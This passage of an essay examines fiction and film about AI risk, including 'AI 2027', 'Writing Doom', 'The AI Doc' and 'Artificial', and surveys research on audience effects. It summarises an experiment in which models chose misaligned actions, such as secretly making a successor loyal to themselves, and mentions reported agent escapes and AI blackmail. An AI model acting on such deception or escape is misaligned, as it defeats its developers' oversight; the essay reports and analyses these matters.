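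The YouTube channel AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video and published a list of its changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the list, the channel cut some plot points for simplicity and made Sable more like existing models, which lack some of the abilities the book gives it. The accompanying page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to critics of the book, including Barnett and his colleagues.

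### The villain nobody can write

*Writing Doom* is about the difficulty that the other two works try to overcome. The writers of a political television drama meet to plan its sixth season, for which the network wants an artificial superintelligence as the villain. Max, a fan fiction writer and doctoral student in machine learning, keeps explaining why their ideas will not work.

The writers in Shepherd's *Writing Doom* want a villain that hates people. Max objects that it doesn't need to hate anyone, since any goal that conflicts with human survival is enough. They suggest that the heroes switch it off, but a superintelligence would have expected this and prevented it. Teaching it to be good would make a touching story, but nobody knows how to do that reliably. A brilliant hero might outwit it, but then it would hardly be a superintelligence. Films have used most of these solutions. Bowman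 disconnects HAL, the human resistance beats Skynet, and Ethan Hunt's team traps the Entity in a storage device. Shepherd's writers reject them because they have agreed to take the word "superintelligence" seriously.

The film needs no computer effects because the AI never appears. The suspense comes from watching the writers run out of ideas, and the mood changes as they realise that the problem with their script might also be a problem in the real world. Their dread is existential, since nothing in the room threatens them, but the film is also quite funny. Shepherd, who works mainly as a freelance video editor, discusses its humour and how to write concisely in the Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024). The institute, which had also funded *Slaughterbots*, gave the film the grand prize in its Superintelligence Imagined contest.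 The film appeared on YouTube on 24 October 2024, according to a blog post for its first anniversary, also titled *Writing Doom* (Pluimers, 2025).

The meeting in Writing Doom looks like an open debate, but one person wrote both sides. The doubters are television writers who raise a sensible objection, hear an answer and move on. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu would have pressed further and asked how Max knows that the machine could foresee every attempt to stop it. A short comedy has no obvious place for the reply.

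### What each detail costs

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though a suspension after an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension with or without one. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the whole story easier to believe. Scenario stories encourage this mistake, which is called the conjunction fallacy.

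The table below applies the point to a plot like the darker ending of *AI 2027*. The percentages are invented. Each one is the chance of a step if all the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes to do most AI research | 60% | 60% |
| The resulting AI pursues goals that nobody intended | 50% | 30% |
| Its makers keep using it despite warnings | 60% | 18% |
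| People cannot regain control | 50% | 9% |
| China steals an earlier model in February 2027 | 30% | 2.7% |
| A committee decides the matter by 6–4 | 10% | 0.27% |
| American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal | 30% | 0.08% |

The complete story has a chance of less than one in a thousand. A critic could truthfully call it wildly improbable, and a reader gripped by it could wrongly think it likely, but both would be overlooking the more important figure, which is the chance that people lose control. That requires only the first four steps, and on these numbers it has a chance of 9%, whether or not a spy steals anything. Most of the real disagreement is about the probabilities of those four steps. Someone who gave each step 90% would arrive at 66%, and someone who gave each 30% would arrive at less than 1%.

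In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. He accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thinks it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses even if each is unlikely. He has a point, because filling in the details exposes gaps. A writer who has to describe what happens in 2028 must work out who makes the robots, which they could skip if they wrote only that "the AI takes over".

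A common defence is that many different stories lead to the same ending, so their chances add up. This is correct for the details. If China steals nothing, for example, something else may keep the companies racing. The defence works less well for the four main steps, because nearly every such story shares them. More stories that assume the fourth step, that people cannot regain control of a misaligned AI, add no evidence for it. If people could regain control, *AI 2027*, the Sable story and any others built the same way would all fail at that step.

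Sceptics can misuse the arithmetic too, because splitting any event into enough steps makes it look unlikely. Twenty steps at 90% each multiply to only 12%. But later steps often become more likely once earlier ones have happened. A company that has ignored three warnings, for example, will probably ignore the fourth.

### Stories as training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including *AI 2027*, reviews of *Ex Machina* and arguments about Skynet. If they learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, then people who write about dangerous AI might help produce it. The *AI 2027* team remarks that science fiction tropes "seem to have a way" of turning up in real AI behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 experiments, in which models seemed to imitate villains from their training text, also suggested this. But the researchers started with models that were already trained and did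 not vary how much those models had learned about AI.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied what language models read about AI during training. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering mentions of non-human characters such as HAL. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs in difficult situations behaved badly in the third version's documents and well in the fourth's. The documents included research papers, news reports, science fiction and film plots.

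The researchers then gave each version thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They based one question on the passage of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs Agent-5. In it, the model has to design its successor, and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Some questions matched the artificial documents, while others came from textbooks and matched none of them. The table shows how often each version picked the misaligned action.

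| Training text | Matched questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affects the answers. But the harm from extra bad examples was small, and it disappeared on the textbook questions. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 51% suggests no firm preference either way. The benefit from good examples was much larger and carried over to questions that the documents had not covered. It also survived further training. The researchers went on to train all four versions as assistants and told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The ordinary version still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with good examples. Oddly, the version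 with extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

The experiment does not show how much of this is due to fiction, because the filter also removed factual writing about AI, and the artificial documents mixed stories with papers and news. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting for days on a computer, as the Hugging Face agents did.

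The AI Futures Project has published a post called "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy" (listed in AI Futures Project, *Sitemap*, 2025). Its scenario, AI 2027, gives one reason not to worry. Agent-4 becomes misaligned because its training rewards results and cannot check honesty, and this would happen even if there were no fictional AIs like HAL for it to imitate. The filtered model, which still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the matched questions, is consistent with that.

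Writers also have little reason to stay silent. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering out most discussion of AI from the training text helped much less than adding good examples, and it would also remove warnings that people can use. One donor-backed project has tried adding good examples on a small scale. An index of Scott Alexander's blog lists a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook for about five thousand novels in which AI goes well. At 80,000 words each, they would total 400 million words, roughly a tenth of the text that Tice and colleagues used to influence one small model. Developers can generate such documents themselves, and in the experiment, training on them lowered average performance on tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

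## Films about the people who build AI: The AI Doc and Artificial

Two films of 2026 use real names, unlike *AI 2027*, in which the company is invented. In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, an anxious film-maker interviews the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Artificial*, actors play the founders of OpenAI in a story that leads up to November 2023, when the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later.

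A film about AI developers avoids most of the difficulties of dramatizing the Hugging Face incident. The audience can see the developers, who argue slowly enough to follow. Viewers also understand a man who wants to be first or feels betrayed by a friend. The danger in such a film comes from rivalry, ambition, and responsibility spread so widely that nobody feels much of it. But the AI may hardly appear, and viewers can learn whom to blame for a disaster without learning how it would happen.

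### An expectant father asks the questions

Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for the documentary *Navalny*, directed *The AI Doc* with Charlie Tyrell. Roher and his partner were expecting a son, and he wanted to know what kind of future the boy would have. In an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, Roher says that in the film he is "a proxy for everyone", an ordinary person trying to find out what is going on.

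As an expectant father, Roher is a good stand-in for the viewer. He can ask an expert what AI is without seeming lazy, and according to ScreenAnarchy's review of *The AI Doc*, the experts found that question harder than it sounds. He also has a reason to care about the world in fifty years. Few people feel much about the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but most can imagine one child growing up. The device adds nothing to the evidence, since Roher would worry about his son whether the chance of catastrophe was one in two or one in a million.

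The interviews took a long time to arrange. Ted Tremper, a producer, sent more than 80 emails to industry leaders and received six replies. Those six people eventually helped him reach the chief executives. The team interviewed more than 40 people on camera, producing about 3,300 pages of transcripts. Elon Musk agreed to take part but never turned up, and Mark Zuckerberg did not return the call. Roher compares the job to fitting outer space, China or the Bible into 90 minutes. ScreenAnarchy describes the film as rushing through its subjects, which is unsurprising given that 90 minutes split among 40 people leaves little more than two minutes each.

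Roher and Tyrell used handmade things instead of digital imagery, including stop-motion animation and the notebook in which Roher is always drawing. This was sensible, because a drawing doesn't suggest that AI has a face or a metal skeleton, and it keeps the viewer's attention on a person who is trying to understand something. Diane Becker, another producer, says the film was out of date from the minute they started making it, but the drawings will probably date more slowly than footage of a chatbot would.

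The interviewees fall roughly into pessimists, who talk about war, mass unemployment and AI that blackmails its programmers, and optimists, who expect medical advances and a life of creativity and freedom. Roher answers both with the word "apocaloptimist". He thinks the apocalypse and the good future are present "at the same time", and that people can still steer between them. ScreenAnarchy's reviewer finds this "frustratingly noncommittal" on the surface, but defends it as a fair reflection of how uncertain everybody is and recommends the film to anyone interested in AI.

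The defence is right that Roher can be unsure how things will turn out, but the two sides' arguments do not cancel out in deciding what to do. If there were a 10% chance of human extinction, the optimists would have a 90% chance of being right, and governments would still have an overwhelming reason to take precautions. A film that presents each side in turn can leave viewers thinking that the sensible response is halfway between alarm and enthusiasm.

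Interviews with the company heads reveal their intentions as poorly as Caleb's sessions in *Ex Machina* revealed Ava's. Altman and his rivals have practised discussing the dangers of their own products for years, and film-makers who depend on their cooperation have some reason to be polite. But viewers can hear these men say that the risk is real, which is more persuasive than hearing it from a campaigner.

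Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, is one of the campaigners in the film. He hopes it will do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. The film-makers intend it as a nonpartisan call to action. Harris wants people to watch it with their friends, church group or colleagues, and believes that if 99% of people understood the basics, they would dislike what they learned. He may be right, but people who share that dislike can still disagree about whether to regulate AI, pause it or race China to build it.

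Nick Holt's documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which premiered at the Tribeca festival in June 2026, also relies on interviews with the people who built AI. Holt chose scientists, programmers and entrepreneurs who had dramatically changed their minds about it. Weitzman (2026), in *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*, found these people scarier than the technology. The first is Geoffrey Hinton, a 78-year-old Nobel laureate who spends his days enjoying nature and says his main mission now is to warn people. A change of mind is better evidence than a settled opinion, because someone like Hinton has to admit that his life's work may do harm. But Holt's method is biased because it leaves out experts who have never been worried.

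In a third documentary, *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, the director could not get an interview with Altman and had a digital imitation made instead. According to a review on RogerEbert.com, *Deepfaking Sam Altman AI Film Review*, the director called it Sambot and began to feel responsible for it. He became attached to the chatbot, much as Theodore does in *Her*.

### A scientist who cannot lie

*Artificial* opened at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026. Luca Guadagnino directed it from a script by Simon Rich, a former *Saturday Night Live* writer. It begins in Toronto in 2003, when Ilya Sutskever, a young prodigy played by Yura Borisov, walks into Hinton's laboratory. Their partnership takes them to Google. Sutskever is convinced that a machine as generally capable as a person can be built in his lifetime, and that the main obstacle is scale. He needs far more data, which will take far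 more money.

Hinton has reservations, but Altman (Andrew Garfield) and Musk (Ike Barinholtz) do not. Sutskever wins them over at a dinner by crying "Feel the AGI!" (artificial general intelligence), and they found OpenAI as a nonprofit that is supposed to put humanity first. Musk leaves because progress is too slow. Altman brings in Mira Murati, makes a deal with Microsoft and releases ChatGPT, and Sutskever realises too late that his friend has been gathering power and ignoring warnings. He persuades the board to dismiss Altman and put Murati in charge, but Altman returns within days.

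Rich writes Sutskever as physically incapable of lying, which makes him a good foil for Altman, whom Garfield plays as a charmer who says whatever will get people to forgive him. Filmweb's *Odwrócony Pinokio* ("Pinocchio in Reverse") connects the trait to a speech in which Hinton recalls that Pinocchio had to be honest, kind and unselfish before he could become a real boy. The list is close to "helpful, harmless and honest", the instruction Tice and colleagues gave their models. The Polish reviewer wonders who the puppet is, since ChatGPT sometimes makes things up, Altman lies for ideals and for revenue, and Sutskever cannot lie at all.

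The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie* describes Altman as a perfect reflection of his own deceptive AI. On this reading, *Artificial* is partly an allegory. Viewers watch a man gain influence by telling people what they want to hear, so they don't have to imagine an AI system doing it. This is an ingenious way to put a misaligned AI on screen, and Garfield can make it both funny and frightening. But the allegory explains deception as a character flaw, and watching Altman would not teach viewers how training could produce an AI like Agent-4.

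The allegory also uses a living person, Altman, as a character. Guadagnino told the cast to stay away from the people they were playing, and only Mark Rylance, who plays Hinton, met the person he plays. In the Los Angeles Times' *Yura Borisov on 'Artificial,' what AI can't do and life after 'Anora'* (2026), Borisov says that he stopped copying Sutskever's mannerisms once he realised that the film was neither a documentary nor a parody. Interia's *Andrew Garfield komentuje utratę dystrybutora "Artifical"* quotes Garfield as saying that he plays the version of Altman in the script. The film is therefore poor evidence about what the real Altman is like. According to Sky TG24's *Artificial di Luca Guadagnino conquista la critica al debutto a NY* (2026), Altman came across the crew filming near his home, saw Garfield dressed exactly like him with a similar backpack, and felt as if he were inside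 a simulation.

### Talk in place of a machine

Most of *Artificial* consists of computer scientists arguing in offices. Filmweb's *ToruńCAMERIMAGE 2026* (2026) argues that Guadagnino turns this into an advantage, because a film about language models can make a spectacle of language. Sutskever, Hinton, Murati and Altman have different accents and switch between jargon, advertising slogans and the slang of friends. Much of the story is about people trying and failing to explain AI to one another.

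Guadagnino also uses images to show what the characters would not admit. In an early scene the sun is behind Sutskever, and Altman has to squint and shield his eyes. A few scenes later Altman puts on sunglasses, and Sutskever has shrunk to a reflection in the lenses. TheWrap's *'Artificial' Review* describes a party where everyone except Altman and Sutskever moves in slow motion, and a campfire where the lighting makes OpenAI's staff look like starved vampires. The characters eat roast meat in nearly every scene, and service workers clear up after them. The reviewer thinks this makes the fear of AI more tangible than talk of doomsday could, and it does for one part of that fear, which is that careless people are in charge.

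The other part gets much less attention. Jason Schwartzman plays a former AI researcher who warns Sutskever that the technology could end in extinction or in machines ruling over people. Altman remarks, "Countries will fall. Industries are gonna collapse." Mother Jones' *Artificial goes after our Silicon Valley overlords* (2026) complains that the film only mentions existential risk in this way, and that the one specific harm it addresses is AI's part in a person's suicide. The critic Joshua Rothkopf, quoted in Filmweb's roundup *Pierwsze reakcje na "Artificial" Luki Guadagnino* (2026), nevertheless found the film's vision as scary as *Colossus*. Sargent shows step by step in that film how people lose control of a machine, while Guadagnino relies on viewers who have already read the news to imagine how it could happen.

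Rich first feared the AI itself. In *I'm a Screenwriter. These AI Jokes Give Me Nightmares*, an essay published during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, he explains that a childhood friend at OpenAI had shown him programs that the public could not use. One, code-davinci-002, wrote parody headlines that he doubted he could beat. He also reports that the programs "seem to want to murder humans" and that they talked about it a lot, even when he asked them to be nice.

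This would have made a memorable scene, but Rich and Guadagnino were probably wise not to build the film around it. Such threats, like the Bing chatbot's talk of freedom, are weak evidence of what a model would do, but an audience would have taken them for the plans of another Skynet. The drawback is that viewers of *Artificial* get no alternative picture of how an AI might go wrong.

### Brilliant, or not deep enough

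The first reviews were mostly enthusiastic. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, called the film "Brilliant. And scary", and praised it for predicting neither utopia nor dystopia. He thought it made a strong case that personality, ego and conflicting agendas are shaping how AI enters the world. Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, found the first half slow, but thought the friendship between Altman and Sutskever kept the film from being a straightforward argument about AI safety. She was most troubled that the people who understand the technology cannot agree on how dangerous it is or who should control it.

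The most damaging criticism comes from ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026). If the danger of AI stems from the moral failures of the people who create it, viewers need to understand those people, but the reviewer finds very few genuine human interactions in the film. Sutskever's only trait is his concentration on his task, and Musk could have come from a television sketch. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI and which therefore has no obvious reason to protect Altman, also complains of caricature. Several critics who liked the film thought Barinholtz's Musk too broad, although Gohil enjoyed him.

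Most critics think Borisov gives Sutskever an inner life, though some disagree. The complaint that Musk is played as a clown is harder to dismiss. An audience that laughs at him learns that he is foolish, but a foolish man could not have done much damage without people who gave him money, worked for him or were afraid of falling behind him, and those people usually have better reasons than he does.

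Neon plans to open *Artificial* in the United States on 25 December 2026, across North America on 6 January 2027 and in Britain on 22 January, according to *New 'Artificial' trailer* (Heath, 2026). At the start of December 2026, only festival-goers, critics and people at private screenings had seen the film, so any claim about its effect on the public would be a guess.

### Why Amazon dropped the film

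Amazon MGM Studios backed *Artificial*, which cost about $40 million, and was originally going to distribute it. In late February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and in June its studio dropped the nearly finished film. In a statement printed in ABC Audio's *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' will no longer be released by Amazon MGM Studios* (2026), the company praised Guadagnino and said that a different studio would serve the film better, but did not explain why. On 30 June Neon announced that it had bought the film after a bidding process, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon* (2026).

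Amazon MGM's motive for shelving *Artificial* is unconfirmed. Bogen (2026), in *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else*, states as fact that executives shelved the film because of the company's business with OpenAI. My Big Plunge's *Neon Acquires Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI Drama 'Artificial' After Amazon MGM Exit* reports that Amazon denied any connection, but does not quote the denial.

The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong. Attack of the Fanboy's *Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman movie 'Artificial' was almost finished*, which relies on reporting by *Variety*, says that test audiences had liked the film and that Amazon had known the script since before Guadagnino joined. Garfield remembers the company as very supportive during the 2025 shoot. Poor test results or surprise at the script therefore cannot easily explain the decision. The investment came between the shoot and the announcement.

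Some evidence also points to an ordinary commercial judgement. Ruimy (2025), in *'Artificial': Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI Movie Struggled to Find a Studio*, relayed a report that Warner Bros. and Paramount had turned down the script months before Amazon's investment, and that some executives thought it dull. After Amazon withdrew, Netflix, A24 and Focus Features also passed on the film, according to The Peoples Movies' *Guadagnino "Unsurprised" At Amazon Dropping New AI Movie*. Focus had released *The AI Doc* in March, so it was not avoiding the subject altogether. But declining to buy a film is a smaller step than giving up one already paid for, and the investment probably played some part in Amazon's decision. Amazon's executives would not have needed an order to protect Altman, since they could see for themselves that the film would be awkward.

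### Would another chief executive have changed anything?

The headline of Ryan (2026), *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, ends with the words "And Here's The Guy Who Did It". The two halves do not fit together very well, because if Altman did it, a better chief executive could have prevented it, while if we were in trouble anyway, he merely had the job. The Daily Beast's reviewer has the same difficulty, finding Altman's return "depressingly inevitable" in Guadagnino's hands but attributing it to greed and ego, which are the failings of particular people.

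If Altman's dismissal had lasted, Murati would have run OpenAI, but the company would still have needed enormous sums for computing and would still have competed with Google. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its biggest investor, unless the board reinstated Altman. If the board had held firm, those employees might have left and built the same systems elsewhere. More recently, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, neither of which Altman runs, have both reported escapes by their own agents, which also suggests that the risk would exist without him.

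*Artificial* contains a systemic story centred on Sutskever, who is honest and wants to cure diseases but is in a hurry. At their first meeting, Hinton asks him whether he has considered the link between knowledge and patience. Sutskever goes to Altman anyway, because he needs more money for larger models than a cautious man will find for him. The most truthful person in the film therefore does as much as anyone to speed up the race, and a viewer who notices this can see that liars aren't the only cause of the trouble. But much of the staging encourages viewers to blame Altman personally. The post-production team even changed Garfield's brown eyes to a bright, unnatural blue, and few viewers will look for a structural explanation when the villain is that easy to recognise.

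Systemic explanations can mislead people too, because they can excuse decisions that particular people made, such as OpenAI's decision to switch off safeguards before the Hugging Face incident. In Movieplayer.it's *Artificial, Guadagnino sorprende con il film su OpenAI*, Guadagnino says that people with great power should be aware of their responsibilities to the community. Competition limits what these people can do, but they still have choices.

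A film that blames individuals hides systemic risk if only the villain behaves badly, but it can convey that risk if a decent person under the same pressure does much the same thing. McKay's *Don't Look Up* doesn't convey it, since nearly everyone with power in the film is a fool. *The AI Doc* includes the heads of three rival companies, so viewers can hardly conclude that one of them is the whole problem. But it interviews them one at a time in a studio, so it doesn't show them competing. In *Artificial*, Guadagnino can show a man choosing to move fast because he is afraid that Google will get there first.

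Viewers who blame Altman might want a new chief executive, while those who blame the race between AI companies might want rules that bind them all. OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, but he returned five days later.

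## What audiences take from films about AI

The public has not yet seen *Artificial*, but people have watched other films about AI for decades, and researchers have questioned some of those viewers.

People who worry about these films often make three claims at once. The first is that films shape what people picture when they hear about AI, such as a robot with red eyes. The second is that films change attitudes, such as support for AI research or for a ban on autonomous weapons. The third is that films change what people think will really happen. These effects don't have to occur together. A person may picture the Terminator but still support AI research and expect only minor malfunctions. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the other two.

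### What comes to mind

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults for the first thing they thought of when they thought about AI. About 11% named something from science fiction. The Terminator or Skynet came up 35 times (fewer than 2% of respondents), *I, Robot* 15 times and HAL or *2001* 10 times. Many more people, 554, gave answers about robots. Some of them were probably thinking of films, since few Americans have encountered a robot more advanced than a vacuum cleaner, but their answers don't show which films, or whether the robots were friendly.

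For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans and let them pick as many images of AI as they liked from a list. Respondents chose helpful robots most often (647 times), ahead of killer robots (527). Film has supplied plenty of both, including R2-D2 and the Terminator.

People mention films far more when they talk at length. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering or worked in IT. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without being asked about it, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced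 them, but seven of them still mentioned it unprompted.

About a third of the students interviewed used films as shorthand at some point. Asked to imagine a very bad future, one answered only, "Like the Matrix!" The shorthand works even for people who have not seen the film, because they have picked up the plot from friends, jokes and pictures online. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Such indirect influence probably complicates research that compares viewers of *The Terminator* with non-viewers.

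### Easy dystopias and thin utopias

Vicsek and Pinter asked each student to imagine a bad future with AI and a good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. The separate question was useful because a person who describes a robot war in detail may not believe it will happen.

Students interviewed by Vicsek and Pinter easily described bad futures, with machine dictatorships, people on the run, or a humanity with nothing left to do, as in *WALL-E*. They described good futures briefly, hoping for better healthcare and education, or for robots that would cook, clean and wash the dishes. The 60 interviews included only a few references to hopeful science fiction, to *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to talk about. Some of those who found the good future easier explained that they wanted it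 to happen, which isn't quite the same as finding it easy to imagine.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think people have a stock of plots, turning points and characters for AI disasters, mostly from science fiction, and no comparable stock for futures in which things go well. The students could imagine extensions of present conveniences, such as the robot vacuum cleaner, but rarely described a society that worked differently from their own.

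The interviews clearly show the gap, but its cause is less clear. Films may explain it, or people may find disasters easier to describe whatever the subject. Dante's Hell was more popular than his Heaven long before films existed. Separating the two explanations would require asking the same students for good and bad futures involving something films have mostly ignored, such as new building materials, and checking whether the gap was smaller. The interviewers also asked about "robots and artificial intelligence" together, and the word "robots" may have reminded students of films.

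Vicsek and Pinter are more worried about politics than about fear. In their view, people who cannot describe a good future with AI will find it hard to argue for one. They suggest *backcasting*, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They also mention contests for hopeful stories, like those Emilia Javorsky's institute has run. These ideas seem worth trying, but the interviews cannot show that people with a clearer picture of a good future would do more to bring it about.

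### Killer robots and the people who watch them

Attitudes are easier to measure than images, and the campaign against autonomous weapons gave researchers a good opportunity to measure them. Charli Carpenter's survey found that calling the weapons "killer robots" made almost no difference to people's attitudes. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were drawing on existing public concern rather than creating it.

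She then examined the films themselves with another political scientist, Kevin Young, in an experiment they summarise on the website Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and franchises, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered it afterwards. Psychologists call the first arrangement *priming*. People who have just been thinking about *The Terminator* may judge armed robots more harshly, even if the survey never suggests they should.

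Neither the "killer robots" label nor the priming had a significant effect on the public as a whole. Only the people who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and they were more opposed still if they were asked about films first. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill. The summary reports which differences were statistically significant, but not how big they were.

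Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans dislike these weapons because of what the weapons would do. Their results make it hard to argue that campaigners frightened the public with a label. But the experiment tested the effect of reminding people of films, not of showing them one. Participants were randomly chosen to see the list of titles first, so the list probably did cause the extra opposition among the fans, but who became a fan was not random. The list is also a weak reminder for people who have already heard the words "killer robots" many times. If it doesn't change their views, films may have no influence on them, or may have influenced them before the survey began.

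Attitudes to autonomous weapons also depend on the situation a survey describes. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which reports a more recent experiment in several countries, American experiments have often used terrorists as the target, which may raise approval. A survey that asks about armed robots in general can therefore find a different level of support from one that specifies an enemy.

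### Why a correlation with viewing proves little

In 2010, Laurel Riek took a robot that copied people's facial expressions to a costumed *Blade Runner* evening in a London warehouse. Visitors filled in a questionnaire before they met the robot. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) combines the answers of 132 visitors with those of 155 people online. Everyone marked which of twelve robot films they had seen and rated eleven statements from a standard scale of negative attitudes towards robots.

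The more of these films people had seen, the less negative their attitudes were. The correlation was −0.28, which means that the number of films seen accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes between people. When Riek and her colleagues looked at each film separately, they found a significant link for only three, all with likeable robots: *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*. They found no significant link for *The Terminator* or *2001*.

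This looks like the opposite of Young and Carpenter's result, although a person can like robots and still not want to arm them. Neither result shows that the films caused the attitude. People who already like robots may choose to watch films about them. Riek and colleagues point out that something else, such as an interest in technology, may lead people both to like robots and to watch the films, and nearly half of their sample had bought tickets to a science fiction event where people dressed up.

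People who watch a lot of robot films may like robots much more than other people do, even if the films have no effect on attitudes. Suppose that 80 of 100 people who are keen on technology watch a lot of robot films, compared with 20 of 100 people who are not keen. Suppose also that 80% of the keen people and 30% of the others like robots, whether or not they watch the films. The heavy viewers then consist of 80 keen people, of whom 64 like robots, and 20 others, of whom 6 do, so 70% of heavy viewers like robots. The same calculation gives 40% for light viewers. A survey would find a gap of 30 percentage points, none of it caused by films.

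Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who are alike in other ways and by questioning the same people twice. Brewer and colleagues did both. They surveyed 1,205 of their respondents again in September and October 2020 and measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. They adjusted for age, education, politics, religion and several other factors, as well as each person's answers in March.

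How often people watched science fiction did not predict their support for AI in March or any change in that support by the autumn. A step up the viewing scale, such as from a few times a month to a few times a week, was associated with a change of 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But support rose by about 0.3 points more among people who followed technology news nearly every day than among those who rarely did, perhaps because the news at the time was mostly favourable.

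Brewer and colleagues found that science fiction viewing was associated with a slightly more favourable change among people who also followed technology news, and a slightly less favourable one among people who often talked about technology. Adding these two combinations to the model, along with a third for news and talk, raised the share of variation it explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%.

The same survey shows why people's images of AI should be considered separately from their attitudes to it. Heavier viewers were more likely to name a fictional AI as their first thought, with the odds rising by about a third for each step up the viewing scale. But people who named one were neither more nor less favourable to AI than everyone else, and heavier viewers were no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control. The films had apparently made people think of HAL and Skynet without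 turning them against AI research.

A picture of fictional AI may influence people more when someone tells them what it means. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that combined such pictures with different ways of presenting real AI. Support for AI was lowest among people who received a menacing picture, such as Skynet, with a message about AI's dangers, and highest among those who received a picture of a harmless helper robot with a message about progress. Campaigners use films in roughly the same way, since a speaker who shows the Terminator usually comments on it.

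### One film with a friendly robot

Assigning films at random is the surest way to deal with the problem of who chooses to watch them. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to one of two full-length films from 2012. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with failing memory becomes friends with the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* follows journalists who interview a man with a time machine, and has no robots. After the researchers excluded anyone who already knew either film, the final sample was 56 people, mostly women in their early twenties.

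Afterwards the students used five-point scales to rate how clearly they understood what a service robot could do for old people, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and how willing they would be to use one. They answered again online about two weeks later.

The robot film gave people a much clearer idea of such robots. Its viewers scored one point higher on clarity than the others, and the difference was still 0.97 points two weeks later. Their willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher, with a standard error of 0.25, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of a third of a point and a rise of nearly two thirds. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

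Appel and colleagues place more weight on an indirect route. The film made the idea of a service robot clearer, people with a clearer idea felt that robots suited them better, and people who felt this were more willing to use one. Statistically, this chain accounts for a rise of about 0.3 points. But the researchers controlled only which film people saw, not who felt that robots suited them, so the later links are correlations and have the same problem as the warehouse survey. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea might also have put some viewers off, which could explain why overall willingness did not rise.

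The robot in *Robot & Frank* is helpful and rather charming. Appel and colleagues recognise that a film like *Ex Machina* could give viewers an equally clear picture of a robot but make them less willing to live with one. No comparable experiment seems to have tested a full-length film about an AI that kills people, even though many people are sure of the effects of such films.

### What people expect to happen

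In a 2020 survey by Nader and colleagues, 228 of the 1,222 respondents (about 19%) ticked "take over the world" when asked what AI can do. People who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to tick it than other respondents.

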